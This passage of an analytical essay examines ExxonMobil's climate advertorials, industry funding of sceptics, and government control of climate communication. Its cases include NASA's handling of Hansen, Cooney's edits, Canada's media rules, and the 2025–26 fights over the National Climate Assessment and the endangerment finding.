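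One advertorial from 2000, headed "Unsettled Science", is an example of selective sharing. It reproduced a graph of past temperatures in the Sargasso Sea, part of the North Atlantic, from the work of Lloyd Keigwin, an oceanographer at the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution. The data were genuine, but Keigwin called the company's use of them "very misleading" because the results had no bearing on whether people were warming the planet and one patch of ocean doesn't represent the whole world.

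The tone of the advertorials changed after 2004. Of the 15 later advertorials that accepted human-caused warming, 14 did so only by implication, for example by discussing how to cut emissions, and 13 used the word "risk". *Rhetoric and frame analysis of ExxonMobil's climate change communications* (Supran and Oreskes, 2021) found that the company's public language also emphasised consumers' demand for energy. This resembles industrial distraction, because demand is one cause of emissions but emphasising it draws attention away from the companies that supply the fuel.

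### The company's defence

ExxonMobil said in an October 2015 statement that it had supported climate research openly for nearly 40 years, and that its scientists had produced more than 50 peer-reviewed publications and contributed to four major IPCC reports. It accused activists of picking out employees' remarks to suggest that the company had reached firm conclusions decades earlier, and said that its researchers had recognised how unsettled the field was.

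The company says its researchers' views matched those of scientists elsewhere. This is largely correct, and Supran and Oreskes say so. They stress that they aren't accusing the company of suppressing its science. But the match makes it harder to excuse advertisements that contradicted those views.

Swarup (2020), a vice president at ExxonMobil, defended the company in *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’*. He objected that the study had covered less than 3% of the company's advertorials in the newspaper and had blurred the difference between Exxon and Mobil. The first objection is weak because most advertorials had nothing to do with climate. The second is better. According to the Daily Caller News Foundation, 25 of the original 36 advertorials appeared before the two companies merged. Mobil bought those, whereas the internal documents came mostly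 from Exxon, and a disagreement between Mobil's advertisements and Exxon's scientists doesn't show that either company contradicted itself.

After Exxon and Mobil merged, 12 of the 16 advertorials that took a position between 2000 and 2004 still expressed doubt, so the combined company contradicted its own research. Mobil also had its own information about climate change. *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (Supran and Oreskes, 2020) quotes a 1983 Mobil report that described warming of 1.7 to 3.3°C as a possible result of doubling carbon dioxide. The report noted considerable uncertainty and warned that national concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. In the early 1990s, Mobil's foundation gave $25,000 a year to climate modelling at Columbia University, partly so that Mobil's scientists could get to know leading experts.

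ExxonMobil also hired Kimberly Neuendorf, a professor at Cleveland State University who had written a textbook on content analysis that the study cited. The Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change* summarises her criticisms. She thought the documents were selected inconsistently, and that the study couldn't show anyone was deceived because it had no data on readers. She mainly objected that people who judge documents for such a study should be independent of it and ideally not know what it is testing. Supran and Oreskes had judged the documents themselves, and Oreskes had already said publicly in 2015 that Exxon had deliberately misled people.

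Supran and Oreskes reply that ExxonMobil paid Neuendorf to help it fight lawsuits and that no peer-reviewed journal has published her report. These are good reasons to read the report carefully, but they don't address her point about who judged the documents. When Supran and Oreskes checked a sample, they agreed on about nine documents in ten, which shows that they applied the same standard but not that a neutral reader would share it. In 2020 they had eight assistants sort the new advertisements for relevance, then again judged the relevant ones themselves.

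Having independent judges classify the documents would be an easy improvement, but it would probably not change the conclusion. If they decided that a third of the 21 doubting advertorials in the original study accepted human-caused warming, the share of advertorials accepting it would rise from 12% to 38%, still less than half the figure for the company's papers. Supran and Oreskes say that the company hasn't disputed how they classified any particular document.

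The critics have interested funders too. The Rockefeller Family Fund, a charity that campaigns on climate change, helped pay for the 2017 study and, as Supran and colleagues disclose, for the study of Exxon's forecasts. It also paid for some of the 2015 reporting. In The New York Review of Books, the fund's leaders explained that they had hoped such findings would build support for strong climate policies. As with Neuendorf, the funder's interest is a reason to check the work, and anyone can do so because most of the advertisements and documents are public.

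ExxonMobil's *Understanding the #ExxonKnew controversy* (2021) describes the affair as a coordinated campaign and points to the company's victory in court. In 2019 a New York judge ruled that the state had failed to prove that ExxonMobil misled shareholders about the costs of climate change. That case was about how the company had accounted for future climate regulation, not whether the advertorials had misrepresented the science.

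### What the trade associations wrote

Oil companies also worked through industry groups. Between 1979 and 1983 the American Petroleum Institute, the main US oil trade association, ran a task force to follow climate research. The task force's members included scientists and engineers from Exxon, Mobil, Texaco, Shell and other companies, according to testimony to the Senate Budget Committee.

The Global Climate Coalition, which opposed binding limits on emissions, represented oil, coal, car and other companies from 1989 to 2002. In 1995 its technical advisers, including one from Mobil, drafted a primer on climate science. In one section they wrote that the theories of "contrarians", who rejected the mainstream view, "do not offer convincing arguments" against the standard account of greenhouse warming. In 2009 Andrew Revkin of *The New York Times* reported that the coalition had agreed to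 drop that section, according to minutes of one of its meetings.

The coalition's decision to drop the section rebutting the contrarians is the closest thing to censorship in the industry's own records. It would hardly have dropped a section that found them persuasive, so it seems to have objected to the conclusion rather than the quality of the work. But it had no power over anyone else's research, and scientists elsewhere were publishing the same rebuttals.

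In April 1998, four months after governments agreed the Kyoto Protocol to cut emissions, a group that included the Petroleum Institute, Exxon and Chevron drafted a "Global Climate Science Communications Plan". The plan defined victory as the point when ordinary citizens and the media recognised uncertainties in climate science, and this recognition had become part of the "conventional wisdom". The group proposed to recruit and train five scientists who had not been prominent in the debate, send them to talk to journalists, and prepare material for schools. The budget included $600,000 for media work, excluding advertising, and $5 million over two years for a centre to supply information to politicians and the press.

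The plan leaked within weeks, and its organisers told *The New York Times* that nobody had formally approved it. It is good evidence of what they wanted but weaker evidence of what they did. It was mainly a publicity plan. Its proposal to recruit new scientists resembles industrial selection, except that the group wanted spokespeople more than studies.

### Paying for research and for opinions

Willie Soon, a researcher at the Harvard-Smithsonian Center for Astrophysics, argues that the sun explains much of recent climate change. In 2015 the environmental group Greenpeace and a partner organisation released documents showing that companies and foundations linked to fossil fuels had given more than $1.2 million for his work over about a decade. The money went to the Smithsonian, which kept part of it for overheads. One contract let Southern Company, an electric utility, comment on papers before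 publication, and Soon called his papers "deliverables" in reports to funders. *The New York Times* found that at least 11 of his papers since 2008 had not disclosed the funding.

Soon replied in a statement that money had never motivated his scientific papers and that he had never hidden a grant. He offered to disclose more if journals demanded the same of all authors. He had sometimes named his funders. In a 2005 article questioning whether carbon dioxide dominated Arctic warming, he acknowledged money from ExxonMobil, the Petroleum Institute and a foundation of the industrialist Charles Koch.

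Failing to disclose a grant breaks a convention, but it doesn't make a result false. The best reason to doubt Soon's conclusion is that satellite measurements show no long-term rise in the sun's output since the late 1970s, while the planet has kept warming. The documents can't show whether he would have reached the same conclusion without the money. If he would have, the grants are a case of industrial selection. If they made him overstate his evidence, they produced sponsorship bias in Reutlinger's sense.

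Companies and foundations also gave money to think tanks and advocacy groups, many of which did little research of their own. *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change*, by the sociologist Justin Farrell (2016), examines about 40,000 texts that 164 sceptical organisations produced between 1993 and 2013. Farrell used a computer model that groups words into topics to compare organisations that had received money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family's foundations with those that hadn't. The funded groups were more likely to produce polarising material, and the topics they wrote about changed differently over time.

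ExxonMobil objects that the Rockefellers also funded Farrell's university department and other critics of the company. A more useful objection is that a company may fund groups that already agree with it, so that the money helps them spread their opinions without changing them. Farrell's comparison can't fully distinguish this from funding that changes a group's opinions. Either way, the public would hear more from the groups the donors preferred.

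Gas companies have supported more respected institutions, including university energy centres. In *Favourability towards natural gas relates to funding source of university energy centres* (2022), Douglas Almond, Xinming Du and Anna Papp used software to rate the tone of more than a million sentences in reports from centres at 26 universities. Centres with heavy fossil fuel funding wrote more favourably about natural gas than about renewable energy. Centres that depended less on this funding were more neutral about gas and more favourable to solar and hydroelectric power.

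A report can take a favourable tone towards gas and still be accurate, since gas emits less carbon dioxide than coal when burned. Gas companies will also naturally fund centres with expertise in gas. Sponsorship bias would produce the pattern the study found, but so would industrial selection.

The table classifies the main practices using the terms from earlier sections.

| Practice | Classification |
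|---|---|
| Exxon's climate modelling | Sound research, much of it published |
| Advertorials that called the science unsettled | Publicity that overstated the uncertainty |
| The Sargasso Sea graph | Selective sharing |
| Dropping the primer's section on contrarians | Close to censorship, but with little effect on the wider literature |
| The 1998 plan | Proposed publicity, with scientists chosen as spokespeople |
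| Grants to Soon | Industrial selection or sponsorship bias |
| Grants to sceptical organisations | Mostly publicity |
| Gas funding for university centres | Possibly industrial selection or sponsorship bias |

Biased research therefore played a smaller part than the weedkiller example might suggest. Removing the bias from journals would have left most of the advertisements unchanged. But a voter who saw only the advertisements could be as misinformed as if the research itself had been biased.

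### Whether the campaigns changed anyone's mind

Neuendorf was right that a study of documents can't show how readers reacted. Supran cites research finding that advertorials affect how important an issue seems to people, but someone can think climate change is important and still be wrong about its cause.

An experiment with about 2,000 Americans, published by Sander van der Linden and colleagues in 2017, gives more direct evidence. People who read that 97% of climate scientists accept human-caused warming raised their estimates of scientific agreement by about 20 percentage points. People who saw the Oregon Petition, the list of supposed dissenters that Anderson had investigated, lowered theirs by about nine points. When people saw both, the effects almost cancelled out. Messages like the petition can therefore mislead people, at least for a few minutes. The experiment didn't measure how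 many people saw such messages in ordinary life or how long they remembered them.

National surveys are harder to interpret. Researchers at Yale and George Mason universities found that the share of Americans who correctly thought human activity was the main cause of warming fell from 57% in late 2008 to 47% in January 2010. Only 34% thought most scientists agreed that warming was happening.

ExxonMobil's advertorials probably don't explain that decline, since by then the company mostly accepted human-caused warming in them, if only by implication. Other sceptical groups were still active, but the country was also in a deep recession, its parties were fighting over a bill to cap emissions, and hackers had just published climate scientists' emails.

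Robert Brulle and colleagues tried to separate such causes in a 2012 study of US surveys from 2002 to 2010. Statements and votes by leading politicians had the strongest relationship with public concern. The economy also mattered, but efforts to inform people about the science had little effect. In *Party Elites or Manufactured Doubt?* (2018), Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula likewise concluded from news coverage that people had many chances to take cues from politicians, who appeared in climate stories far more often than organised sceptics did.

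These findings are evidence against the idea that voters learned their doubts mainly from industry advertisements. They are weaker evidence about the campaigns as a whole, which might have worked through politicians. If a company's donations and a think tank's briefings persuade a senator to doubt climate science, and voters then copy the senator, a study that measures the effect of the senator's speeches will attribute most of the company's influence to the senator. But a senator who already disliked regulation might have welcomed the briefings and would have doubted the science without them.

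Matthew Hornsey and colleagues reported in 2018 that the link between conservative views and climate scepticism was stronger and more consistent in the United States than in 24 other countries. If conservative values alone led to scepticism, the link should be similar everywhere, so the difference suggests that conditions in the United States contributed. But the United States has both unusually well-funded sceptical organisations and unusually polarised parties, and the comparison can't separate their effects.

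A campaign can also change a majority by persuading a small share of voters. If 54% of voters would otherwise have accepted human-caused warming, changing the minds of one in twelve of them would reduce the figure to 49.5%. An effect that small would be very hard to detect among other influences on opinion, but it could decide a referendum.

### Policy and the courts

Governments might have resisted climate policy even if nobody had doubted the science, because people can accept every finding and still object to a policy's cost. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 against joining any treaty that would seriously harm the economy or exempt developing countries from new limits. The 1998 plan came nine months later, so it can't have caused that vote. Mobil was already making the same economic argument in its advertorials, but so were trade unions worried about jobs.

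According to briefing notes for a US official who was to meet the Global Climate Coalition in June 2001, President George W. Bush had rejected the Kyoto Protocol partly because of the coalition's input. This is some evidence that the coalition influenced the president, but the remark may have been intended to flatter the coalition, and the notes don't specify whether the input concerned science or money.

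The clearest estimate of an effect on policy concerns lobbying rather than doubt about science. In *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy*, Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode (2019) compared what companies spent on lobbying over the US emissions bill of 2009–10 with what each stood to gain or lose. They estimated that lobbying reduced the bill's chance of becoming law by 13 percentage points. If that is right, companies could substantially affect climate policy without changing any voter's beliefs about the climate.

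Cities and states have sued oil companies for deceiving the public, but the rulings of 2025 did little to settle the causal question. In January a New York judge dismissed New York City's case against ExxonMobil, Shell, BP and the Petroleum Institute. The city had argued that consumers cared about the climate effects of fossil fuels and that the companies had fooled them by failing to mention those effects, and the judge said these claims contradicted each other. In February a New Jersey judge dismissed that state's case, ruling that federal law governed it. In May Colorado's supreme court allowed a similar case by the city and county of Boulder to proceed, without ruling on whether the companies had deceived anyone.

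The New York judge's reasoning is sensible for recent customers, most of whom know that burning petrol warms the planet. It applies much less to newspaper readers in 1997. They knew less to begin with, and the advertisements cast doubt on the fact that the judge thought everyone now knew.

### Whether the doubt reached scientists

Stephan Lewandowsky, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues (2015) argue in *Seepage* that public doubt also affected climate scientists. Their main example is the "pause", a period beginning around 1998 when the planet's surface warmed more slowly than in the preceding decades. Contrarians said that global warming had stopped. Lewandowsky and colleagues consider the slowdown an ordinary fluctuation, yet scientists wrote many papers about the "pause" or "hiatus", and the IPCC discussed it in its 2013 report.

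They suggest three psychological reasons. Scientists whom critics call alarmists may become overcautious to avoid confirming the stereotype. People who constantly hear a minority view may overestimate how many others hold it. Scientists who think they are immune to propaganda may adjust what they say because they expect the propaganda to sway everyone else.

Richard Betts, a climate scientist at Britain's Met Office, disagreed, replying that climatologists had studied natural variations for decades and needed no encouragement from contrarians to ask why warming had slowed. Research on the slowdown did produce useful results, for example about how the Pacific Ocean takes up heat, so scientists can do sound work on a question even when they borrow a misleading word for it from public debate.

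*Seepage* offers a plausible explanation but little direct evidence that the pressure changed what scientists concluded. A test could compare the attention scientists gave to the slowdown with the attention they gave to equally short periods of unusually fast warming. If they treated the slow periods as a puzzle and the fast ones as noise, public doubt would be a likely reason. Such uneven treatment would be a bias towards understating the problem among the experts on whom Anderson's careful layperson relies.

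## Government control of climate research

Oil companies could publicise doubts about climate science, but they had little power over climate scientists. Governments employ many of those scientists, pay for their satellites and ocean buoys, and publish much of what the public reads about the climate. A government can therefore prevent a finding from being published or stop a study before it starts. It can also leave the research alone and control only what its agencies and their staff tell the public.

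Most of the disputes in the United States and Canada over the past twenty years began over official communications to the public. A scientist whose agency cancels a press release can still publish in a journal, so the evidence remains available. But few voters read journals, and many would trust a space agency more than an oil company or an environmental group.

### NASA's press office and James Hansen

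James Hansen, who had presented his forecasts to Congress in 1988, ran a NASA climate laboratory in New York. In December 2005 National Public Radio asked to interview him, and NASA's headquarters press office refused. A few weeks later he told *The New York Times* that officials were trying to silence him. In September 2006, 14 senators asked NASA's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, to look into it. Investigators interviewed 59 witnesses, read more than 10,000 pages and examined six computers.

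The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Investigative Summary Regarding Allegations that NASA Suppressed Climate Change Science* (2008) concluded that from autumn 2004 to early 2006, NASA's press office had "reduced, marginalized, or mischaracterized" the climate science it gave the public through news releases and interviews. The political appointees in charge said that many draft releases were badly written or too technical. The scientists and most of the career press officers believed that the office was protecting the administration's policies, and the investigators found them more persuasive. The investigators judged whether a claim was more likely true than not, a far weaker standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

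The investigators also confirmed that the office had refused the radio interview partly because it feared Hansen would discuss policy as well as science. NASA attributed the decision to one junior political appointee, but the investigators thought the appointee had acted consistently with how the whole office handled climate change.

However, they found no evidence that NASA had interfered with the research itself. Its scientists continued to publish in journals and speak at conferences. In a separate audit of four NASA centres, none of the 287 authors surveyed said that management had suppressed their research or that they knew of anyone this had happened to. If those authors were representative and answered candidly, it is very unlikely that more than about 1% of authors at those centres had papers suppressed.

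The investigators also found no credible evidence that senior NASA or administration officials had ordered the press office to play down climate change. Mark Bowen, who wrote *Censoring Science* about the affair, argued on Daily Kos (2008) that new details in the same report were evidence to the contrary, and that NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, had probably known what was happening to Hansen. The finding about the White House is weaker than the finding about research, because the investigators couldn't use search warrants or grand jury subpoenas and the White House science office never answered their request to interview more of its staff.

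The attempt to keep Hansen quiet failed badly, since his complaint made the front page. The news releases that the office dropped or weakened probably mattered more, because hardly anyone outside NASA knew about them.

### Philip Cooney's edits

Philip Cooney lobbied against limits on greenhouse gases for the American Petroleum Institute until he became chief of staff of the White House Council on Environmental Quality in 2001. In October 2002 he edited a draft government report and removed a passage about research suggesting that climate change would shrink mountain glaciers and snowpack. He considered the passage speculative. Rick Piltz, an official in the government's climate research programme, resigned in 2005 and gave marked-up drafts to *The New York Times*. Cooney left the White House days after the paper published them and took a job at ExxonMobil.

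Congressional investigators obtained more than 27,000 pages of documents for the House Oversight Committee's *Political Interference with Climate Change Science*, which the Democratic majority issued in December 2007. They counted at least 294 edits by Cooney and his colleagues to the strategic plan for federal climate research. By their count, 181 of the edits exaggerated or emphasised uncertainty and 113 played down the human role in warming.

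Cooney testified that he didn't have final responsibility for any of these documents, and that his office had commented on them in the ordinary way alongside other agencies. A research plan is also a natural place to discuss uncertainty, since it is used to decide what scientists should find out next. The committee approved its report on a party-line vote. AIP (2007), the news service of the American Institute of Physics, quoted the defence that the administration had provided about $37 billion for climate science since 2001.

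The spending shows that the administration hadn't shut down research, but a government can pay for good studies and still misdescribe them. The tally of edits includes only changes that weakened the case for human-caused warming, so it can't show how many strengthened it. An editor who only wanted accuracy would presumably have made both kinds. The glacier passage is better evidence than the tally, because Cooney, a lawyer, overruled scientists on a scientific point.

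A survey by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, suggested that such interference was fairly common. According to the House Oversight Democrats' *Committee Holds Hearing on Political Influence on Government Climate Change Scientists*, 150 federal climate scientists reported a total of at least 435 incidents in the previous five years. The group had sent its questionnaire to more than 1,600 scientists but received only 279 replies, and scientists with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. But even if none of the others had experienced interference, about 9% of those who received the questionnaire had.

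### Canada's media rules

In 2007, under Stephen Harper's Conservative government, Canada's environment department introduced a media policy that required scientists to get approval before speaking to journalists. Press officers often asked journalists for their questions in advance and supplied agreed answers. Other departments had similar rules. A leaked internal analysis estimated that media coverage of climate science had fallen by more than 80%.

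The rules also applied outside climate science. In January 2011 the journal *Science* published a study by Kristi Miller, a government geneticist, on why so many salmon were dying in the Fraser River. The Privy Council Office, which serves the prime minister, stopped her from giving interviews about it. Anyone with access to the journal could read her findings, but Canadians could not hear her explain them on the radio.

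In 2013 the scientists' union, the Professional Institute of the Public Service of Canada, hired the polling company Environics to survey 15,398 federal scientists, researchers and engineers. The 4,069 who replied (26%) gave these answers:

| Statement | Share of those who replied | Minimum share of everyone invited |
|---|---|---|
| Not allowed to speak freely to the media about their work | 90% | 24% |
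| Prevented from answering the public or the media in the past five years | 37% | 10% |
| Asked to exclude or alter information for non-scientific reasons | 24% | 6% |

The last column assumes that nobody who didn't reply would have agreed with the statement. The true figures probably lie between the two columns.

The 90% figure received the most attention but is the least informative. Employees of most large organisations can't speak freely to the media about their work, and someone who needed permission and always got it could have agreed with the statement. The 24% figure is more serious because it concerns the content of the information. Even on the most cautious assumption, officials had asked almost a thousand people to change or leave out something for non-scientific reasons.

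Justin Trudeau's government lifted many of the restrictions after it took office in late 2015. When the union repeated the survey in 2017, 53% still said they couldn't speak freely. That is a large fall, but it also suggests that scientists can remain cautious after the rules that made them cautious are lifted.

### Who should speak for a government

Harper's government maintained that ministers speak for their departments, and there is a good democratic argument for this. Voters can remove a minister but not a civil servant. A scientist who campaigns for a carbon tax in an agency's name uses authority that voters gave to someone else. If a party wins an election after promising not to introduce that tax, its government's press officers shouldn't work against that promise. NASA's worry that Hansen would talk about policy therefore had some basis.

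Winning an election gives a government the authority to set policy, such as rejecting emissions cuts, but no special knowledge of what is happening to the glaciers. Voters also need accurate information to judge the people they elected. If ministers control what the public learns about floods or fish stocks, they control some of the evidence about whether their own policies are working.

A sensible rule would let government scientists explain their findings to anyone who asks and give their own opinions on policy if they make clear that they speak for themselves, while leaving official policy statements to ministers. NASA adopted a similar policy in 2006. A minister who finds the research unconvincing can still say so in public, where other scientists can respond.

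### The National Climate Assessment

Since 1990, US law has required a national assessment of climate change and its effects at least every four years. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Global Change Research Program (USGCRP)* describes the programme that produces the assessment and coordinates climate research across federal agencies. The assessment's authors collect existing research rather than doing new experiments, and work out what it implies for American farms, coasts and cities, which helps people who could never read the thousands of papers behind it.

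The Fifth National Climate Assessment came out in 2023. In April 2025 the Trump administration dismissed the sixth assessment's authors, more than 400 people according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration's climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). In the dismissal email, the administration said only that the assessment's scope was under review. That summer the government took the fifth assessment offline. Climate.us, a site independent of the government, put up a complete copy, according to its *Climate experts respond to the government's plan* (2026).

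Within days of the dismissals, the American Geophysical Union and the American Meteorological Society invited scientists to submit papers on climate change in the United States for a joint collection across their journals. The collection gave the former authors somewhere to publish, but readers must weigh the studies for themselves, and no law requires the government to receive it.

In July 2026 the administration revived the office that produces the National Climate Assessment. Waldman (2026), in *The administration has a new climate change office*, reported that a critic of mainstream climate science would run it. The new director, Matthew Wielicki, is a geologist and former assistant professor at the University of Alabama. Zoe Lofgren, a senior Democrat in the House of Representatives, asked the White House to remove him. In *Ranking Member Lofgren Urges Removal of Wielicki* (2026), her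 office calls him a climate science denier with no training in the field. His supporters see his appointment as an overdue correction, and Rotter (2026), in *Trump Admin Hires Skeptic to Run National Climate Assessment*, argues that scrutiny by someone inclined to question an assessment is a "stress test". That would describe a sceptical reviewer's work well, but a director also helps decide what the next assessment will contain.

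### Whether the assessment was one-sided

The most detailed case against the fifth assessment is in the Climate Working Group's *Summary of Errors in the Fifth National Climate Assessment*, an unfinished draft that the government released during a lawsuit. Its main criticism is about the assessment's use of RCP8.5, a scenario in which greenhouse gas emissions rise steeply throughout the century. According to a comment in the margin, the assessment mentions this scenario and its successor more often than all others combined. For example, the assessment said that mass fish deaths in northern lakes would double by mid-century under RCP8.5, but gave no figure for any other scenario. The draft also criticises the assessment for emphasising deaths from heat over the larger expected fall in deaths from cold, and for ignoring the benefits of carbon dioxide for crops.

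In August 2026 the administration proposed to amend the fifth assessment because it relied on high-emission scenarios. UN scientists had said earlier that year that a worst-case scenario was not plausible (SEJ, *Trump Administration Proposes Changes To Biden-Era Climate Report*, 2026). The administration gave the public about two weeks to comment.

Robert Kopp, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, agrees with critics that RCP8.5 isn't a likely future, but says in *Comment on proposed amendment to the Fifth National Climate Assessment* (2026) that it was never meant to be one. Researchers designed it to match the 90th percentile of the scenarios published by 2007. One recent set of projections gives only a 0.5% chance that the extra heating in 2100 will exceed the level in RCP8.5. The fifth assessment labelled this scenario "Very High", but Kopp points out that its "Very Low" scenario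 is even less likely. If the objection is to improbable scenarios, it should presumably apply to both, but the amendment targets the high ones.

Kopp also defends using high scenarios. Climate models that simulate a lot of heating show what happens at 3°C or 4°C of warming, which the world could also reach more slowly under a different scenario. Engineers design flood defences for unlikely storms for much the same reason.

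He is right that an unlikely scenario can be useful, and the assessment labeled RCP8.5 "Very High," which rebuts the charge that it presented the scenario as the expected future. But the complaint about the fish is still partly valid, because a reader who sees only the result for an extreme scenario can't tell what would happen in a moderate one. The obvious remedy is to print both figures, but the whole assessment was taken offline, which left readers with neither.

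The draft's own proposals would have replaced one distortion with another. It suggested limiting the next assessment to futures with no more than 3°C of warming. Kopp cites a projection, based on current policy and technology trends, with a median of 2.8°C in 2100 and a 95th percentile of 3.9°C. If the upper half of that distribution is roughly normal, the limit would exclude the hottest outcomes, which have a combined probability of nearly 40%.

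The comments in the margins also show people looking for evidence to support a conclusion they had already reached. One commenter asks whether anybody wants to search the public record for "some of the more egregious examples". Another, who admits to not being an expert on the assessments, doubts the claim that the assessments ignore most kinds of change other than climate, because they seem to cover nearly all of the listed subjects.

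The draft proposes that a government committee nominate some of the new authors directly. It objects to two past authors, Zeke Hausfather and Katharine Hayhoe, because Hausfather works for a company with an interest in carbon offsets and Hayhoe works for an environmental group. Conflicts of interest are a fair concern if the same rule applies to authors on every side. The draft is evidence of what some advisers wanted, but only weak evidence of why the White House had dismissed the 400 authors.

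### Websites, data and budgets

The administration also removed or rewrote many smaller sources. In January 2025 the Department of Agriculture told staff to take down web pages about climate change. Farmers and environmental groups sued, and in May the department agreed to restore the pages. In December 2025 the Associated Press reported that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had removed references to human activity from its web page on the causes of climate change. The page still discussed natural causes, so it could have misled readers about the causes instead of just leaving them uninformed.

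The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration stopped updating its list of weather disasters that cost at least a billion dollars. The agency could have adjusted the figures or added a warning to address critics' reasonable objection to the list, which was that disasters become more expensive as people build more houses in risky places, even if the weather stays the same. The scientist who had run the list moved to Climate Central, a non-profit, and revived it there in October 2025.

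Copying web pages and datasets, which volunteers can do in minutes, doesn't replace measurements that were never made. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to stop requiring most large industrial sites to report their greenhouse gas emissions. Outsiders can estimate some of those emissions by satellite, though less precisely than a factory can from its own fuel records.

Budget cuts can have the same effect, but the government can defend them more easily. No field of research has a permanent right to public money, and voters may prefer lower taxes or better hospitals. The administration's budget request for 2026 would have cut NASA's science spending by nearly half, including its research on stars and planets. That research doesn't threaten oil companies, so the proposed cuts seem to reflect a low opinion of the value of science in general. Congress rejected most of them in January 2026.

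In December 2025 the White House budget director, Russell Vought, announced a plan to break up the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, which he called "one of the largest sources of climate alarmism in the country". He said that important work such as weather research would move elsewhere. Vought objected to what he took to be the centre's message rather than to its cost.

### The Climate Working Group

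In spring 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, chose five researchers to write a critical review of climate science. They were John Christy, Judith Curry, Steven Koonin, Ross McKitrick and Roy Spencer, all well-known critics of mainstream views. Their report, published in July, accepted that carbon dioxide warms the planet but argued that the warming would probably do less economic damage than people commonly believe.

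Wright wrote in the foreword that he had exerted no control over their conclusions. This may well be true, but he knew what these five thought before he chose them. He didn't need to control their conclusions, just as drug companies didn't have to influence the heart researchers whose methods already suited them. If one climate researcher in twenty shared the group's general outlook, the chance of picking five such people at random would be one in 3.2 million. Readers can therefore learn a lot from the five researchers' agreement about how Wright chose them, but very little about how other experts see the evidence.

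The Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration's Secret "Climate Working Group" Violated Federal Law* (2026) quotes emails released in the lawsuit that show the group's purpose. The Fund was one of the organisations that sued. In April 2025 an Energy Department official told the group's members to update the science relevant to the endangerment finding, the EPA's 2009 decision that greenhouse gases threaten public health and welfare. The official added that "the EPA team asked that the document be DOE-branded", meaning it should carry the Energy Department's name. The EPA then cited the group's report 22 times when it proposed to repeal the finding.

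Such a group can still be useful. The hundreds of like-minded authors who write a large assessment can become complacent and miss things that a team of critics may notice. Readers can also allow for a one-sided review if they know it is one-sided. But this group wrote its review in secret, and the EPA used it as a basis for policy.

More than 85 scientists, including Kopp, published a detailed rebuttal within weeks. Hausfather complained that the group had taken one figure from his research on past climate models and ignored his main finding, that most of the models had forecast warming accurately. If he is right, this was selective sharing. The National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine, which advise the government, concluded that the evidence of harm had strengthened since 2009. Some sceptics question the academies' impartiality too.

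The Environmental Defense Fund (2025) and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued under the Federal Advisory Committee Act, a 1972 law that requires outside groups advising the government to hold open meetings, make their records public and have a fairly balanced membership. Wright disbanded the climate working group in September 2025. E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group* reports that in December the Justice Department stopped contesting the claim that the government had broken the law, and the judge ordered the Department of Energy to hand over the records.

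On 30 January 2026 the judge, William Young, ruled that the law did apply to the group and that the Energy Department had violated it. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright*, he found that releasing the records had repaired the harm, and he dismissed the EPA from the case because there was no persuasive evidence that it had broken the law. Young ruled on procedure, not on whether the group's science was right, and the report stayed on government websites.

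### The repeal of the endangerment finding

The EPA repealed its 2009 endangerment finding and all its greenhouse gas limits for vehicles in February 2026. Its proposal had argued, in part, that the science was too uncertain to support the finding. The final rule, EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), dropped that argument. The administrator still had "concerns" about the underlying science but made no new scientific finding.

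The EPA mainly made a legal argument: Congress had written the Clean Air Act to deal with local and regional pollution, and a policy as important as limiting greenhouse gases needs a clear decision by Congress. Someone could accept this serious democratic argument while believing everything in the National Climate Assessment. The agency also argued that the limits were futile, because even ending all emissions from US vehicles would change global temperature and sea level by less than the margin of error in measuring them.

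The futility argument is weaker. US vehicles produce about 3% of the world's greenhouse gases. If all emissions came from 33 sources of that size, each government could call its own source negligible, although together they would cause all the warming.

E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA's big climate rollback* suggests why the EPA dropped the scientific argument. The working group was tied up in litigation, and critics had filed many objections in the public record, the strongest being the National Academies' report. Open criticism therefore seems to have kept a poor scientific argument out of the final rule, but the EPA still repealed the vehicle limits on other grounds.

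The working group's draft is still at issue in court. According to Harvard's environmental and energy law programme (EELP), 24 states and several cities challenged the repeal in March 2026. In a July motion, quoted in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (Menton, 2026), the challengers argued that the EPA had based its original futility argument on the draft, then replaced it with a new analysis that nobody had been able to comment on. Menton, who supports the repeal, calls this objection trivial and accuses the challengers of stalling. By mid-August the court had not scheduled arguments on whether the repeal was lawful.

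### Which episodes count as censorship

The table sorts the episodes by what the public lost and whether they meet the definition of censorship.

| Episode | What was lost | Censorship? |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's news releases | Official voice | Yes |
| The refusal of Hansen's interview | Official voice | Probably |
| Cooney's edits | Official voice | Yes, where he removed sound findings |
| Canada's media rules | Official voice | Only where officials blocked or altered findings |
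| Dismissal of the assessment's authors | Future research | Probably |
| Removal of the fifth assessment and web pages | Official voice and easy access to findings | Mostly yes |
| Broad cuts to science budgets | Future research | No |
| The plan to break up the Colorado centre | Future research | Yes, if carried out for the reason Vought gave |
| The Climate Working Group's report | Nothing directly | No |
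| The repeal of the endangerment finding | Nothing directly | No |

The dismissal of the 400 authors is the hardest case to judge because they hadn't written their report yet, so nobody can compare what the government did with what it would have done about a reassuring report. But most of the authors were volunteers, so dismissing them saved little money, and the administration didn't criticise their work. It later put a critic of mainstream climate science in charge of the programme. The administration therefore probably objected to what it expected the authors to conclude.

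NASA's press office censored climate research by giving the public a distorted account of it. This was milder than anything Lysenko did, and it didn't interfere with the journals. Some people wouldn't count a government's control of its own official statements as censorship, on the grounds that a government can't censor itself. An agency doesn't have to publicise every paper its staff write, but taxpayers had funded this research, and NASA had a legal duty to share it as widely as practicable.

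The working group's report shows that a government can bias the public record without censoring anyone. By commissioning it, Wright added a slanted document to that record and gave it the authority of a government department.

### What voters could still find out

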